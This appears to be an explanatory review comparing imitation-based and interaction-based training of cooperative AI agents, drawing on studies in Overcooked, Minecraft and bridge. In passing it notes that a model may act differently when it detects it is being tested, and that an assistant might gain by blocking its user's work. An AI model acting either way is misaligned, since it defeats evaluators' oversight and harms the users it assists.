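# Training by Interaction and Training by Imitation: Which Social Dispositions AI Agents Acquire

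## What is being compared: copying people and acting with them

An AI agent that works with people has to decide when to wait, when to step in, whose plan to follow, and what to do after a mistake. Developers have two broad ways of teaching it to do this. They can train it to copy records of what people did, or let it act alongside people (or programs that stand in for people) and reward it according to the results. Most chat assistants get both, copying first and reward afterwards. The question is whether the two methods produce agents with different social habits, in how they adapt to a partner, pick up conventions, help, and cooperate when cooperating means giving something up.

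*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares two assistants for the video game Minecraft, one trained by copying people and the other by acting with a simulated person. In both cases the assistant helps a player build a house from a blueprint that only the player can see. It moves around the same small plot as the player and can place or break blocks. The last stage of the first assistant's training used recordings of an experienced player helping other people build, and trained it to do what that player had done at each moment. The second assistant practised with a simulated builder, and the two shared a score. They gained a point for each correct block, whoever placed it, and lost a point for each wrong one. The assistant received no points for acting like a human helper.

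### The basic terms

A policy is an agent's rule for acting. Given a situation *s*, it assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each available action *a*. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) gives the usual form of that total, the expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

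Behaviour cloning takes recorded situations, each with the action a person took, and adjusts the policy to make those actions more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −ln π(*a* | *s*) over the recordings, and it needs no reward. The same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when it is applied to a language model and a set of example responses. The formula does not include what happened after each action, so a move that got in the partner's way counts as much as one that helped, unless somebody filtered the recordings beforehand.

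In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. A human model is a program that predicts or imitates human behaviour and takes a person's place during training. A human proxy is a similar program reserved for testing. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used all three in a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. They recorded 12 to 17 games per kitchen layout played by pairs of people, split the recordings in two, and trained a clone to imitate the players in each half. The agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other. The split matters because an agent can learn the quirks of the clone it trains with, and researchers who tested it with the same clone would mistake that for skill with people.

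### Two choices, six combinations

"Imitation" describes what an agent learns from, and "interaction" describes where its experience comes from. An agent can learn from how closely it resembles a person or from the outcome, and its experience can come from old recordings, a simulated partner, or live people. Either way of learning can be combined with any of these sources, so imitation and interaction are not opposites.

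| Learning signal | Recorded logs | Simulated partner | Live people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: do what a person did or would do | Behaviour cloning; supervised fine-tuning | Adversarial imitation | DAgger (copying with live corrections) |
| Reward: get a good outcome | Offline reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a human model; self-play | Reinforcement learning from partners' scores |

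Offline reinforcement learning learns from recorded rewards without acting at all. The recordings must contain the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. From these the algorithm estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. These estimates can be far too high for actions that nobody tried in the recordings, so conservative Q-learning, the method Hong and colleagues used, lowers them. Unlike cloning, offline reinforcement learning can join pieces of different recordings. For example, in one game a cook might abandon a plate on the counter, and in another a cook might pick up a nearby plate. The algorithm can combine the two and learn that leaving a plate beside a partner gets the partner to serve the soup, though nobody in the data did this on purpose. Hong and colleagues chose offline learning because trial and error on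 real people can be unsafe and a faithful simulator of people is hard to build.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, does the reverse and keeps copying but gives up the fixed recordings. A plain clone learns only from situations the expert reached, so once it errs it may land somewhere unfamiliar, where its errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes cloning the expert, letting the clone act, asking the expert for the right action in each situation the clone got into, adding those answers to the data, and training again. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. Its place in the "live people" column needs a caveat, because the expert is a teacher who supervises the learner,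 and in a social task the teacher and the partner could well be two different people.

On-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger, has become common in language models. A student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model grades each step. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* separates the same two choices as the table above: supervised fine-tuning gives detailed feedback on text from elsewhere, reinforcement learning gives sparse feedback on the model's own text, and on-policy distillation gives detailed feedback on the model's own text. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. Because the teacher is another model, any social habits the student copies come from people only indirectly, if at all.

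Adversarial imitation uses reinforcement learning to copy people. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) put two agents in a virtual playroom, where one gives an instruction and the other carries it out. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agents' behaviour from recordings of people, and the agent following the instruction earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as human. The method belongs in the copying row because the reward it maximises measures resemblance to people. The group combined it with ordinary behavioural cloning.

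The remaining cell, reward from live partners, is nearly empty. The DeepMind group called training with people the ideal but impractical, because if an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a human judge has to watch about a thousand attempts to see one worth rewarding. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) recommended cloning people first and adding human-assigned reward later. An agent trained in that order would start the live stage with habits copied from people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual second stage for chat assistants, is close to this cell but doesn't quite fit. Its reward comes from people's judgements, but as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, those people typically compare single responses to the same conversation. Such raters don't have to deal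 with the effects of the assistant's choices on later turns.

### Why most comparisons change several things at once

The Minecraft assistants differ in much more than their learning signal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, and an expert helped in only half of them, so the copying assistant had nine sessions of help to imitate. It had first trained on 10,000 simulated episodes of building, which taught it what builders tend to do but not how to assist them. The rewarded assistant practised with a different simulated builder, which combined cloning with planning. It met situations that its own mistakes produced, and it could generate new sessions for as long as the computing budget lasted. It also learned to predict the hidden house and the builder's next move, and used those predictions to search ahead. If the two assistants then treat people differently,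 the objective, the partner, the situations met or the amount of data could be the cause. The study set out to compare whole ways of building an assistant, which limits what anyone can conclude from it about imitation itself.

Comparisons between neighbouring cells of the table are more informative. Cloning and offline reinforcement learning can use the same recordings, so only the training signal differs. Adding live corrections to cloning changes the situations the agent learns from, but it also adds data. Self-play and training with a model of a human can use the same algorithm and reward, and differ only in the partner.

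Even the last of these has a possible confound, which Carroll and colleagues raised about their own work. A model cloned from human behavior acts more randomly than an agent trained by self-play, so an agent that trains with it meets a wider range of situations. The benefit of training with a human model might come from that variety rather than from the model's resemblance to a human. They thought this unlikely, partly because other agents that should have been robust to unfamiliar situations still did badly, but they could not rule it out.

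### What counts as a social disposition

A social disposition is a stable tendency in how an agent treats others across partners and situations. The related term in AI evaluation is "propensity". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do), and gives "dispositions" as another name for propensities. For example, an agent may be able to step aside for a partner but rarely do it.

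Tendencies are awkward to measure because more is not always better. A cook who never gives way causes collisions, and two cooks who always give way will stand in a corridor waiting for each other. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into a formula. If θ is the strength of the agent's tendency, the probability that a task goes well is proportional to

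σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the lower and upper edges of the range that suits the task, and *a* sets how sharp the edges are. Success is likely inside the range and falls away on both sides. Remove the upper edge and the formula reduces to the standard one for ability, where more always helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object to summing up a tendency in a single score, since the score depends on the mix of situations in the test and may confuse unwillingness with inability. A measured tendency earns the name by predicting behaviour on tasks that played no part in measuring it, and theirs did so, although only one of the four they studied (introversion) was plainly social.

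*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies and distinguishes three that everyday language often confuses. Cooperativeness is a preference for joint outcomes, altruism places value on other people's gains, and competitiveness is a preference for coming out ahead. An agent can be both cooperative and competitive, like a good team player. The battery is new, and its 8,376 items were written by one language model and rated by another. The two models agreed exactly on the intended range for 30.5% of the items and to within one level for 83.2%. The items are also multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, and an agent's answers to them are weaker evidence of its tendencies than its conduct with a partner who reacts.

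A team score in a game like Overcooked has the opposite weakness. The conduct is real, but the score records only how many soups the pair delivered. One of Carroll's kitchens is a ring in which two cooks walking in opposite directions will collide unless one turns round. A pair in which the human always turns round could deliver as many soups as a pair that takes turns yielding. To learn about the agent's disposition, one has to look at who yielded. It also helps to test whether the habit persists with a new partner, and to watch how the agent responds to correction. For example, when the Minecraft builder breaks a wrongly placed block, the assistant might remove the others like it or put the broken one back.

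### Whether cooperation costs anything

In a common-payoff game, such as Overcooked or the Minecraft task, all players receive the same reward. An agent that helps its partner in such a game also helps itself, so its behaviour cannot show which it would do if it had to choose. Testing that requires a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

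*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places these games on a scale that ends in pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Many of the field's famous results, such as those in chess and Go, came from games of pure conflict, which leave no room for cooperation. Such games are rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues argue that researchers need to study mixed-motive games as well as common-payoff games, because trust, deception and commitment become problems only when interests diverge.

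Even cooperation in a mixed-motive game isn't enough to show that an agent has a cooperative disposition. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit, and the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes that kind of pure altruism from the cooperativeness it wants to see, which should persist when some of the other players are exploiters. The Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives further reasons for doubt about language models. The classic games probably appear in the training text, and small changes of wording can alter a model's choice. A model with little strategic skill may cooperate because it failed to identify the advantage of defecting, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The Foundation suggests examining narrower properties across many tasks, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment even when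 doing so leaves it worse off.

### How researchers test these agents

The easiest test to run pairs the agent with a human proxy. Researchers can run hundreds of games overnight and repeat them exactly. But the proxy is a clone and shares the defects of other clones. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes repeated a useless move indefinitely, so they had to add a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. More seriously, the clones did not learn. Real people work out an agent's habits within a few minutes and adjust, so a proxy cannot show whether an agent and a person would settle into a way of working together.

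Studies with people solve this problem, but a good score in them may reflect the person's flexibility more than the agent's. They are also small. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with a single type of agent. In the Minecraft study, each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. The other four, in random order, were alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert. This design allows comparisons within the same person, but it shows little about how a working relationship develops over weeks.

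Partners can rate things the score leaves out, such as whether the assistant understood what they were trying to do. But ratings measure approval, and people sometimes approve of help that did them no good. The DeepMind groups supplemented live sessions with scripted tasks that a program could mark, and the 2020 study also used ratings from people who watched videos. The scripted tasks had their own bias. Human players fell short of perfect marks on them, partly because their idea of a finished task differed from the programmers'. The people who tested the 2021 agent in live sessions did not look for its failures or try to talk it into bad behaviour, so its success rate describes how it behaves with partners who mean well.

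## The case for imitation: human behaviour already contains human social habits

Supporters of imitation first argue that a reward for good social behaviour is hard to write. DeepMind's *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* describes this problem in the Playhouse, a larger version of the virtual playroom. Scripted tests often failed to recognise good behaviour. A person asked to name a toy's colour may say "blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", and the script has to anticipate every acceptable answer. For "lift", someone must decide how high an object must go and whether the same height applies to a table. Correcting the scoring of counting questions could shift the results by up to 30%. The paper warns that an agent rewarded by such rules would behave less naturally. These rules covered only simple jobs like naming colours and counting toys, and a rule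 for when to interrupt a partner would be much harder to write.

Recordings of people avoid the problem. Two people working together take turns and ask when an instruction is unclear, and the recording includes both habits whether or not a researcher thought to look for them. The team recorded nearly three years of play between pairs of people and trained its agent to copy the players who carried out instructions. The agent tidied rooms and asked clarifying questions, though no researcher had told it to. The people giving it instructions judged it successful over 70% of the time, about three quarters of the rate for human players in the same role. At first it could not follow the new verb "to clear", but about an hour of human demonstrations brought it near its best performance. Recordings of people also contain impatience and rudeness, and an agent trained to imitate them copies these too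 unless developers filter the recordings or add other material, such as documents about good conduct.

A clone also gets no reward for exploiting anyone, whereas reward-based training tends to find any weakness that increases reward. Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*. In the bidding phase of bridge, partners can exchange information only through their bids, and human players have devised many incompatible systems for this. The researchers cloned WBridge5, a championship-winning program that bids in a standard human system, and then improved the clone by searching for better bids. When the search used the clone as its model of the opponents, it produced agents that did well against the clone but not against WBridge5. The researchers concluded that the search had exploited weaknesses specific to the clone.

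The clone was still a good starting point for further training. As a partner for WBridge5, it scored 0.12 points per deal worse than a second WBridge5. The researchers then trained it further with a fixed copy of the clone as its partner, and with extra search during play it scored 0.48 better than a second WBridge5. Another agent started from the same clone but practised with copies of itself. It beat WBridge5 by 0.85 points per deal when partnered with its own copy, but as a partner for WBridge5 it scored only 0.12 better than a second WBridge5. Practising with the fixed clone seems to have kept the first agent closer to the shared bidding system. Researchers have cloned human players of the card game Hanabi for a similar purpose.

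### Imitation as a starting point

The DeepMind researchers argue for using imitation to build what they call a behavioural prior, a policy that already responds much as a person would and that later training can adjust. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives one reason for building the prior first: without it, there are few successes to reward at the start. A judge's verdict carries up to one bit of information if the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 0.011 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

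The other reason rests on a formula called the performance difference lemma. Let π\* be the human's policy, π the agent's, and *d*(*s*) how often the human reaches situation *s*. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent would collect by taking action *a* in that situation and then carrying on in its own way. The human's total reward exceeds the agent's by

Σₛ *d*(*s*) Σₐ [π\*(*a* | *s*) − π(*a* | *s*)] · *Q*(*s*, *a*).

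An untrained agent rarely reaches the situations in which people do well, so it gets little practice at the choices that account for the gap between its reward and a human's. If it acts exactly as the human does in every situation the human reaches, that gap disappears. This holds for any reward, including one that nobody can write down, so a perfect copy is as good a partner as the original, provided that its partners react to it as they did to the original.

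A small experiment in the same study supports starting with a clone. Agents had to put a named object on a bed, and the group had 40,498 human recordings of the task being done successfully. A plain clone put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. An agent trained by adversarial imitation, with reward for seeming human, never improved on its random start. Combining the two methods worked reasonably well, which suggests that this kind of reward is better for changing existing habits than for creating new ones. However, extra training in recognising objects and matching words to images helped the clone about as much, so part of the clone's problem was perception. DeepMind later added reward from human judges to an imitation-trained agent.

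### What a clone learns

Both DeepMind teams used the usual cloning loss, but with a policy that takes in everything observed so far:

*L* = −(1/*B*) Σₙ Σₜ ln π(*a*ₙₜ | *o*ₙ₁, …, *o*ₙₜ),

where *n* runs over a batch of *B* recordings, *a*ₙₜ is what the person did at step *t* of recording *n*, and *o*ₙ₁, …, *o*ₙₜ are what the person had observed up to then. The loss comes from the probability of a whole recording, which is a product of the chance of each action and the chance of each new observation. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the observation terms drop out because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. In a social task, those terms include the partner's reactions. Cloning therefore needs no model of how people react, which makes it cheap, but it also gives the agent no experience of how they would have reacted to something else.

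The logarithm penalises overconfidence. The person's action adds 0.51 to the loss if the clone gave it a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 if the clone gave it 0.01. A clone minimises its loss by matching the proportions of actions in the records, which can be a poor way to coordinate.

In a hypothetical corridor, 60% of people always pass on the left and 40% always pass on the right. Two people pass smoothly if they make the same choice. A clone with no memory goes left 60% of the time, so with a random partner it passes smoothly with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. It would do better to go left every time, which works with 60% of partners. The clone reproduces the population's 60/40 split, but it switches between sides, which no person in the population does.

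If the same partner comes back, repeating the partner's last choice is an even better rule, and it never fails from the second meeting on. A reward for smooth passing would favour this rule. A clone can also learn it if the clone has a memory, the recordings follow the same pairs over several meetings, and the recorded people followed their partners' choices.

### Mistakes that compound

The lemma guarantees equal performance only for a perfect copy, and real clones make mistakes. Ross and colleagues restate a bound on the resulting loss that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over *T* steps, the clone's average total loss is at most the expert's plus *T*²ε. The bound grows with the square of *T* because one early mistake can spoil every later step. With 100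 steps and one error per thousand, the average extra loss would be at most 0.1 if each error affected only its own step, but the bound allows 10. In some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of *T*.

Recordings of two people working well together in a shared kitchen may never show what to do after blocking the partner's way. A clone trained on those recordings may therefore block its partner once and stay there. Its accuracy at predicting the recorded actions is a poor guide to whether it has this problem. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, agents that had also practised by acting predicted recorded human actions less accurately than pure clones but carried out instructions better.

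One reply is live correction, as in DAgger, which reduces the extra cost to roughly *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert could recover in a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. In the worst case, *u* is as large as *T* and there is no improvement. A cook can recover quickly from dropping an onion, but may need the rest of the task to regain a partner's trust.

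Another way to limit compounding errors is to collect more data, which works better than researchers once thought. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid error that grows with the square of the number of steps, *T*, without live correction. The result assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that uses one policy for every step and can represent the expert exactly. With *n* recordings and *N* candidate policies, the clone then falls short of the expert by at most order *T* ln *N* / *n*. Under these conditions, live correction offers no general advantage.

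People don't always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary their behaviour, the quadratic dependence on task length can return, though not if mistakes are easy enough to recover from. Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game also copied trained programs, so they provide little evidence about copying people.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task if it controls something continuous, such as a robot's joints, but at most polynomially if it makes discrete choices, such as words. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) offers two remedies, gathering more varied demonstrations and having the robot commit to several actions at a time. The second may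 work because the robot acts on slightly old observations, since *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that robots do about as well when they choose one action at a time from such observations. Choosing eight movements at a time clearly improved DeepMind's Playhouse agent, though the team was unsure why.

### Partners who do something new

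Some situations never appear in the recordings, however many there are. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a coordinator that recommends actions to several agents, like a navigation app advising drivers. Let *J*ᵢ(σ) be how well agent *i* does when everyone follows coordinator σ, and let σ\* be the expert coordinator that σ imitates. The value gap is the most that any agent loses when the copy replaces the expert:

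maxᵢ [*J*ᵢ(σ\*) − *J*ᵢ(σ)].

This assumes that the drivers do as they are told. A coordinator's regret, *R*(σ), is the most that any one agent could gain by doing something else while the others obey:

*R*(σ) = maxᵢ,ᵩ [*J*ᵢ(σ, φ) − *J*ᵢ(σ)],

where φ is agent *i*'s alternative plan. The regret gap is *R*(σ) − *R*(σ\*).

A copy can have no value gap and still have a large regret gap. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the expert's recommendations always follow one path, so the recordings show no other. The copy matches the expert on that path. If one agent deviates, the game enters a state missing from the recordings, where the expert would have known how to respond but the copy might recommend anything. The regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game, even with unlimited recordings.

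An agent trained by imitation might learn from recordings of two flatmates who always share the washing-up. The recordings do not show how either would treat the other if one stopped. If the agent's own flatmate stopped, it might wash up for both or leave the dishes, and its training does not determine which. An agent that copied only cooperative pairs could therefore be easy to exploit.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, proved a similar result for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For any method that learns only from fixed recordings, there is a game in which its agents remain exploitable even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how the game works. However, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that an exact copy cannot be exploited if the experts were in equilibrium (none could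 gain by changing strategy alone) and the recordings cover every state. Even an imperfect copy leaves little to exploit if each expert's strategy was the best one whatever the others did. Some courtesies might meet this last condition, but sharing the washing-up does not.

These are worst-case proofs, and large collections of human behaviour contain plenty of quarrels and broken promises. It is unclear how often the problem matters in practice. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) notes that most experiments in this area rely on strong assumptions or study cooperative tasks.

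Live correction also helps here, if the expert can say what to do after each possible deviation. Tang and colleagues' method of this kind keeps the regret gap to order *u**T*ε, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Freihaut and colleagues found a more efficient algorithm, although halving the exploitability it permits can still multiply the number of questions to the expert by 256. Tang and colleagues also analysed a learner that practises in the environment, without questioning the expert, while trying to match the recorded behaviour. Its guarantee against deviating partners was no better than cloning's, because both lack information about how the expert would have responded.

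### When a clone mistakes its own actions for evidence

A clone with a memory can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the world, an error that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns from recordings that leave out what the expert knew. When the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It treats its own choice like the expert's, which revealed where the prize was only because the expert already knew.

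Let *h* be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what follows. If the model treats its own action like an expert's, it updates its estimate of *h* to

P(*h* | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(*h*) · P(*a* | *h*) · P(*o* | *h*, *a*).

The correct update leaves out P(*a* | *h*), because the model chose *a* without knowing *h*. Ortega and colleagues compared it with the faulty update on a choice among five slot machines, using a model of an expert who knew the best machine and usually played it. They show three runs of twenty rounds for each update. Two of the three runs with the faulty update settled on a wrong machine, while all three with the correct update ended up playing mostly the best one.

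This affects whether the clone in the corridor learns to follow its partner. Suppose it remembers its own and its partner's past choices, but the people in its recordings never changed sides, so each person's last choice perfectly predicts the next. The clone then picks a side at random at the first meeting and sticks to it, as if that first choice had revealed what kind of person it was. It passes 52% of partners smoothly every time and clashes with the other 48% every time.

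Now suppose that half the recorded people moved to their partner's side after a clash and half never did. After its first clash, the clone has a one-in-two chance of switching. If it doesn't switch, its record looks like that of someone who never does, so it doesn't switch after later clashes either. It ends up clashing permanently with 24% of partners. If it stopped treating its own past choices as evidence, it would have a one-in-two chance of switching after every clash, and nearly all pairs would soon pass without clashing. If everyone in the recordings had moved to their partner's side, the clone would too, and it would match every fixed partner from the second meeting on.

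More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they all lack the hidden fact, but live correction by an expert who knows it would. This procedure resembles DAgger, but it removes an error that would persist no matter how powerful the model or how large the dataset. The problem also shrinks when visible cues reveal the hidden fact. If people in the corridor visibly lean towards their side as they approach, and the recorded people responded to that, the clone can respond to its partner's lean directly and its own history hardly matters.

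Some newer clones are built to use more of the history. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) observe in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* that people in the same situation act differently, partly because of what has happened before. Their system, MIMIC, uses a window of recent states and actions to generate a short description of a strategy, such as moving left to coordinate, and acts on it for a fixed number of steps before generating another. A vision-language model supplies the descriptions used in training. In Overcooked, MIMIC scored higher with human proxies than other clones did, so better imitation can improve coordination without any reward. This result comes from proxies rather than people, however, and self-delusion is still possible because the window includes the agent's own actions.

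## The case for learning through interaction: an agent must see how people respond to it

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant's actions should complement the user's actions instead of predicting or replacing them. Like other supporters of interactive training, they think developers should aim for something other than a perfect copy of a human helper. They contrast this with autocomplete tools such as the early GitHub Copilot, which suggested the code a programmer would probably write next and could not ask what an ambiguous request meant. In Minecraft, if a player has just marked out the foundations of a house, a good assistant would start digging instead of marking them out again.

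To complement people, an agent has to anticipate what they will do, including how they will respond to it. Cloning gives it no practice at this, but interactive training does, because the agent's reward depends on what its partner does next.

### Why wrong expectations cost more in a shared task

Programs that learned Go or Dota by playing against other programs later did well against human experts, although they had not played against people in training. Carroll and colleagues think this training worked because those games are competitive, and they explain why with two small game trees. In each tree, the AI moves left or right, then the human does, and the game ends.

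In the competitive tree, the AI assumes that the human will always choose whatever is worst for the AI. Under that assumption, going right is worth 3 and going left is worth less, so the AI goes right. If the human then makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same reward. The AI goes left because it expects the human to choose the 8 on that branch. The human chooses the other option, and both players get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

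Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the AI's payoff when it plays *a* and the human plays *b*. The competitive AI picks the *a* that maximizes min_b *u*(*a*, *b*), so no opponent can push its payoff below 3. The cooperative AI picks the *a* that maximizes max_b *u*(*a*, *b*), but it gets that payoff only if the human plays the *b* that produces it. Even in competition, an agent that counts on its opponent to blunder can lose badly, while one that overrates its opponent only misses some opportunities.

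A cooperative agent could also play safe, but it would then miss the 8 with partners who would have found it. Suppose the right-hand branch always yielded 4. If the human finds the 8 with probability *q*, going left yields 1 + 7*q* on average, which is more than 4 when *q* is above 3/7. The agent therefore can't choose well without a decent estimate of what this partner tends to do.

### The best response

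The best response makes this precise. Let πₕ be the person's policy and π the agent's. Their joint return is

*J*(πₕ, π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where *b*ₜ is the person's action at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the agent's, and *R* is the reward they share. The best response to πₕ is the policy π that makes *J* as large as possible. The formula contains no term for resembling the person. For an agent without a memory, always going left in the corridor is a best response.

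Once πₕ is fixed, the person becomes part of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding a best response to a fixed person is then a single-agent problem with incomplete information, which standard reinforcement learning can at least attempt. Carroll and colleagues trained their Overcooked agent this way, with a clone as the fixed person. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a best response to one person will work well with anyone else.

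### The assistance game

So far the agent has known what it was trying to achieve, but human assistants often don't. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *b*, *a*; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

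The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, not to adopt them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot that watches its owner have coffee every morning should learn to make coffee, not to want it. The reward also covers both players' actions, which matters because, as Laidlaw and colleagues warn, an assistant rewarded only for its own work might gain by preventing the person from working.

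Asking questions and accepting corrections help the robot find out θ, so it has reason to do both even though no rule of the game requires it to. Suppose a user wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The reward is 10 for doing the right thing, −10 for doing the wrong thing, and −1 for asking. Guessing A is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while asking and then acting on the answer is worth 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that copies human helpers who asked 20% of the time and otherwise guessed A gets 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 on average.

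Asking is not always the best response. If the more likely option has probability *p*, guessing it is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so asking is better only when *p* is below 0.95. An assistant that knows its user well should therefore act without asking. Waiting is worth 9, the same as asking, if the user's next move will reveal the goal and a short delay subtracts 1.

Corrections matter because they are evidence. After watching the person for a while, the assistant should update its beliefs to

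P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) · Πₜ πₕ(*b*ₜ | *s*ₜ, θ).

Suppose the assistant starts on A, and this user objects 80% of the time when the assistant is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. An objection cuts the probability of A from 60% to about 9%. Silence raises it to about 88%, so the assistant learns something even when the user does nothing. Both updates depend on πₕ, the assistant's model of the user. If the user is too polite to object as often as πₕ predicts, the assistant will become overconfident in A when the user stays silent.

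People also have reasons to behave differently in front of a learner. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items of office stationery, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values staples at 0.51 each and paperclips at 0.49. Alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert at work would conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Recordings of experts working alone would not show people teaching in this way.

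However, the asking example supports live practice less than it seems to. The copier did badly because the helpers it copied rarely asked, and a copy of helpers who always asked would have earned 9. An agent that learned from recorded outcomes could also have discovered that asking leads to better results. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant on recorded text alone to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The study was small, but it suggests that an assistant can learn from existing data to complement people and keep out of their way.

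A good objective also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. In Minecraft, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses mostly lost points. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game in which the assistant, before acting, sees the human's action but not the goal behind it. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. They also found algorithms that approach this limit over many rounds. These algorithms require the human to follow a prescribed learning rule and to change strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up, which would be hard for a real user.

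### What a training partner cannot teach

An agent that learns from its partner's reactions can learn only from the reactions that partner has. Carroll and colleagues' clone never adjusted to the agent, so the agent could not learn to make use of people's adjustments. Ignoring a person's learning can also harm them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested assistants on simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. An assistant with a correct model of how these people learned improved results for most of them. An assistant that assumed its partner already knew the best option, apart from occasional slips, could leave that partner worse off than with no help.

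*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) also points out that a single clone gives an agent no practice with different kinds of people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) adds that a clone trained on players of mixed ability often plays at a middling level. An agent that practises with it may never learn to respond to a strong player.

A partner that always gives way rewards an agent for pushing ahead, even when the two share a score. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow passage. If exactly one steps aside, the team loses 1 point, and if both or neither do, it loses 5. An agent trained with a partner who always steps aside learns to push ahead, because that is the best response to that partner. If the agent then meets people who step aside only 30% of the time, pushing ahead loses the team an average of 3.8 points per meeting, while giving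 way would lose 2.2.

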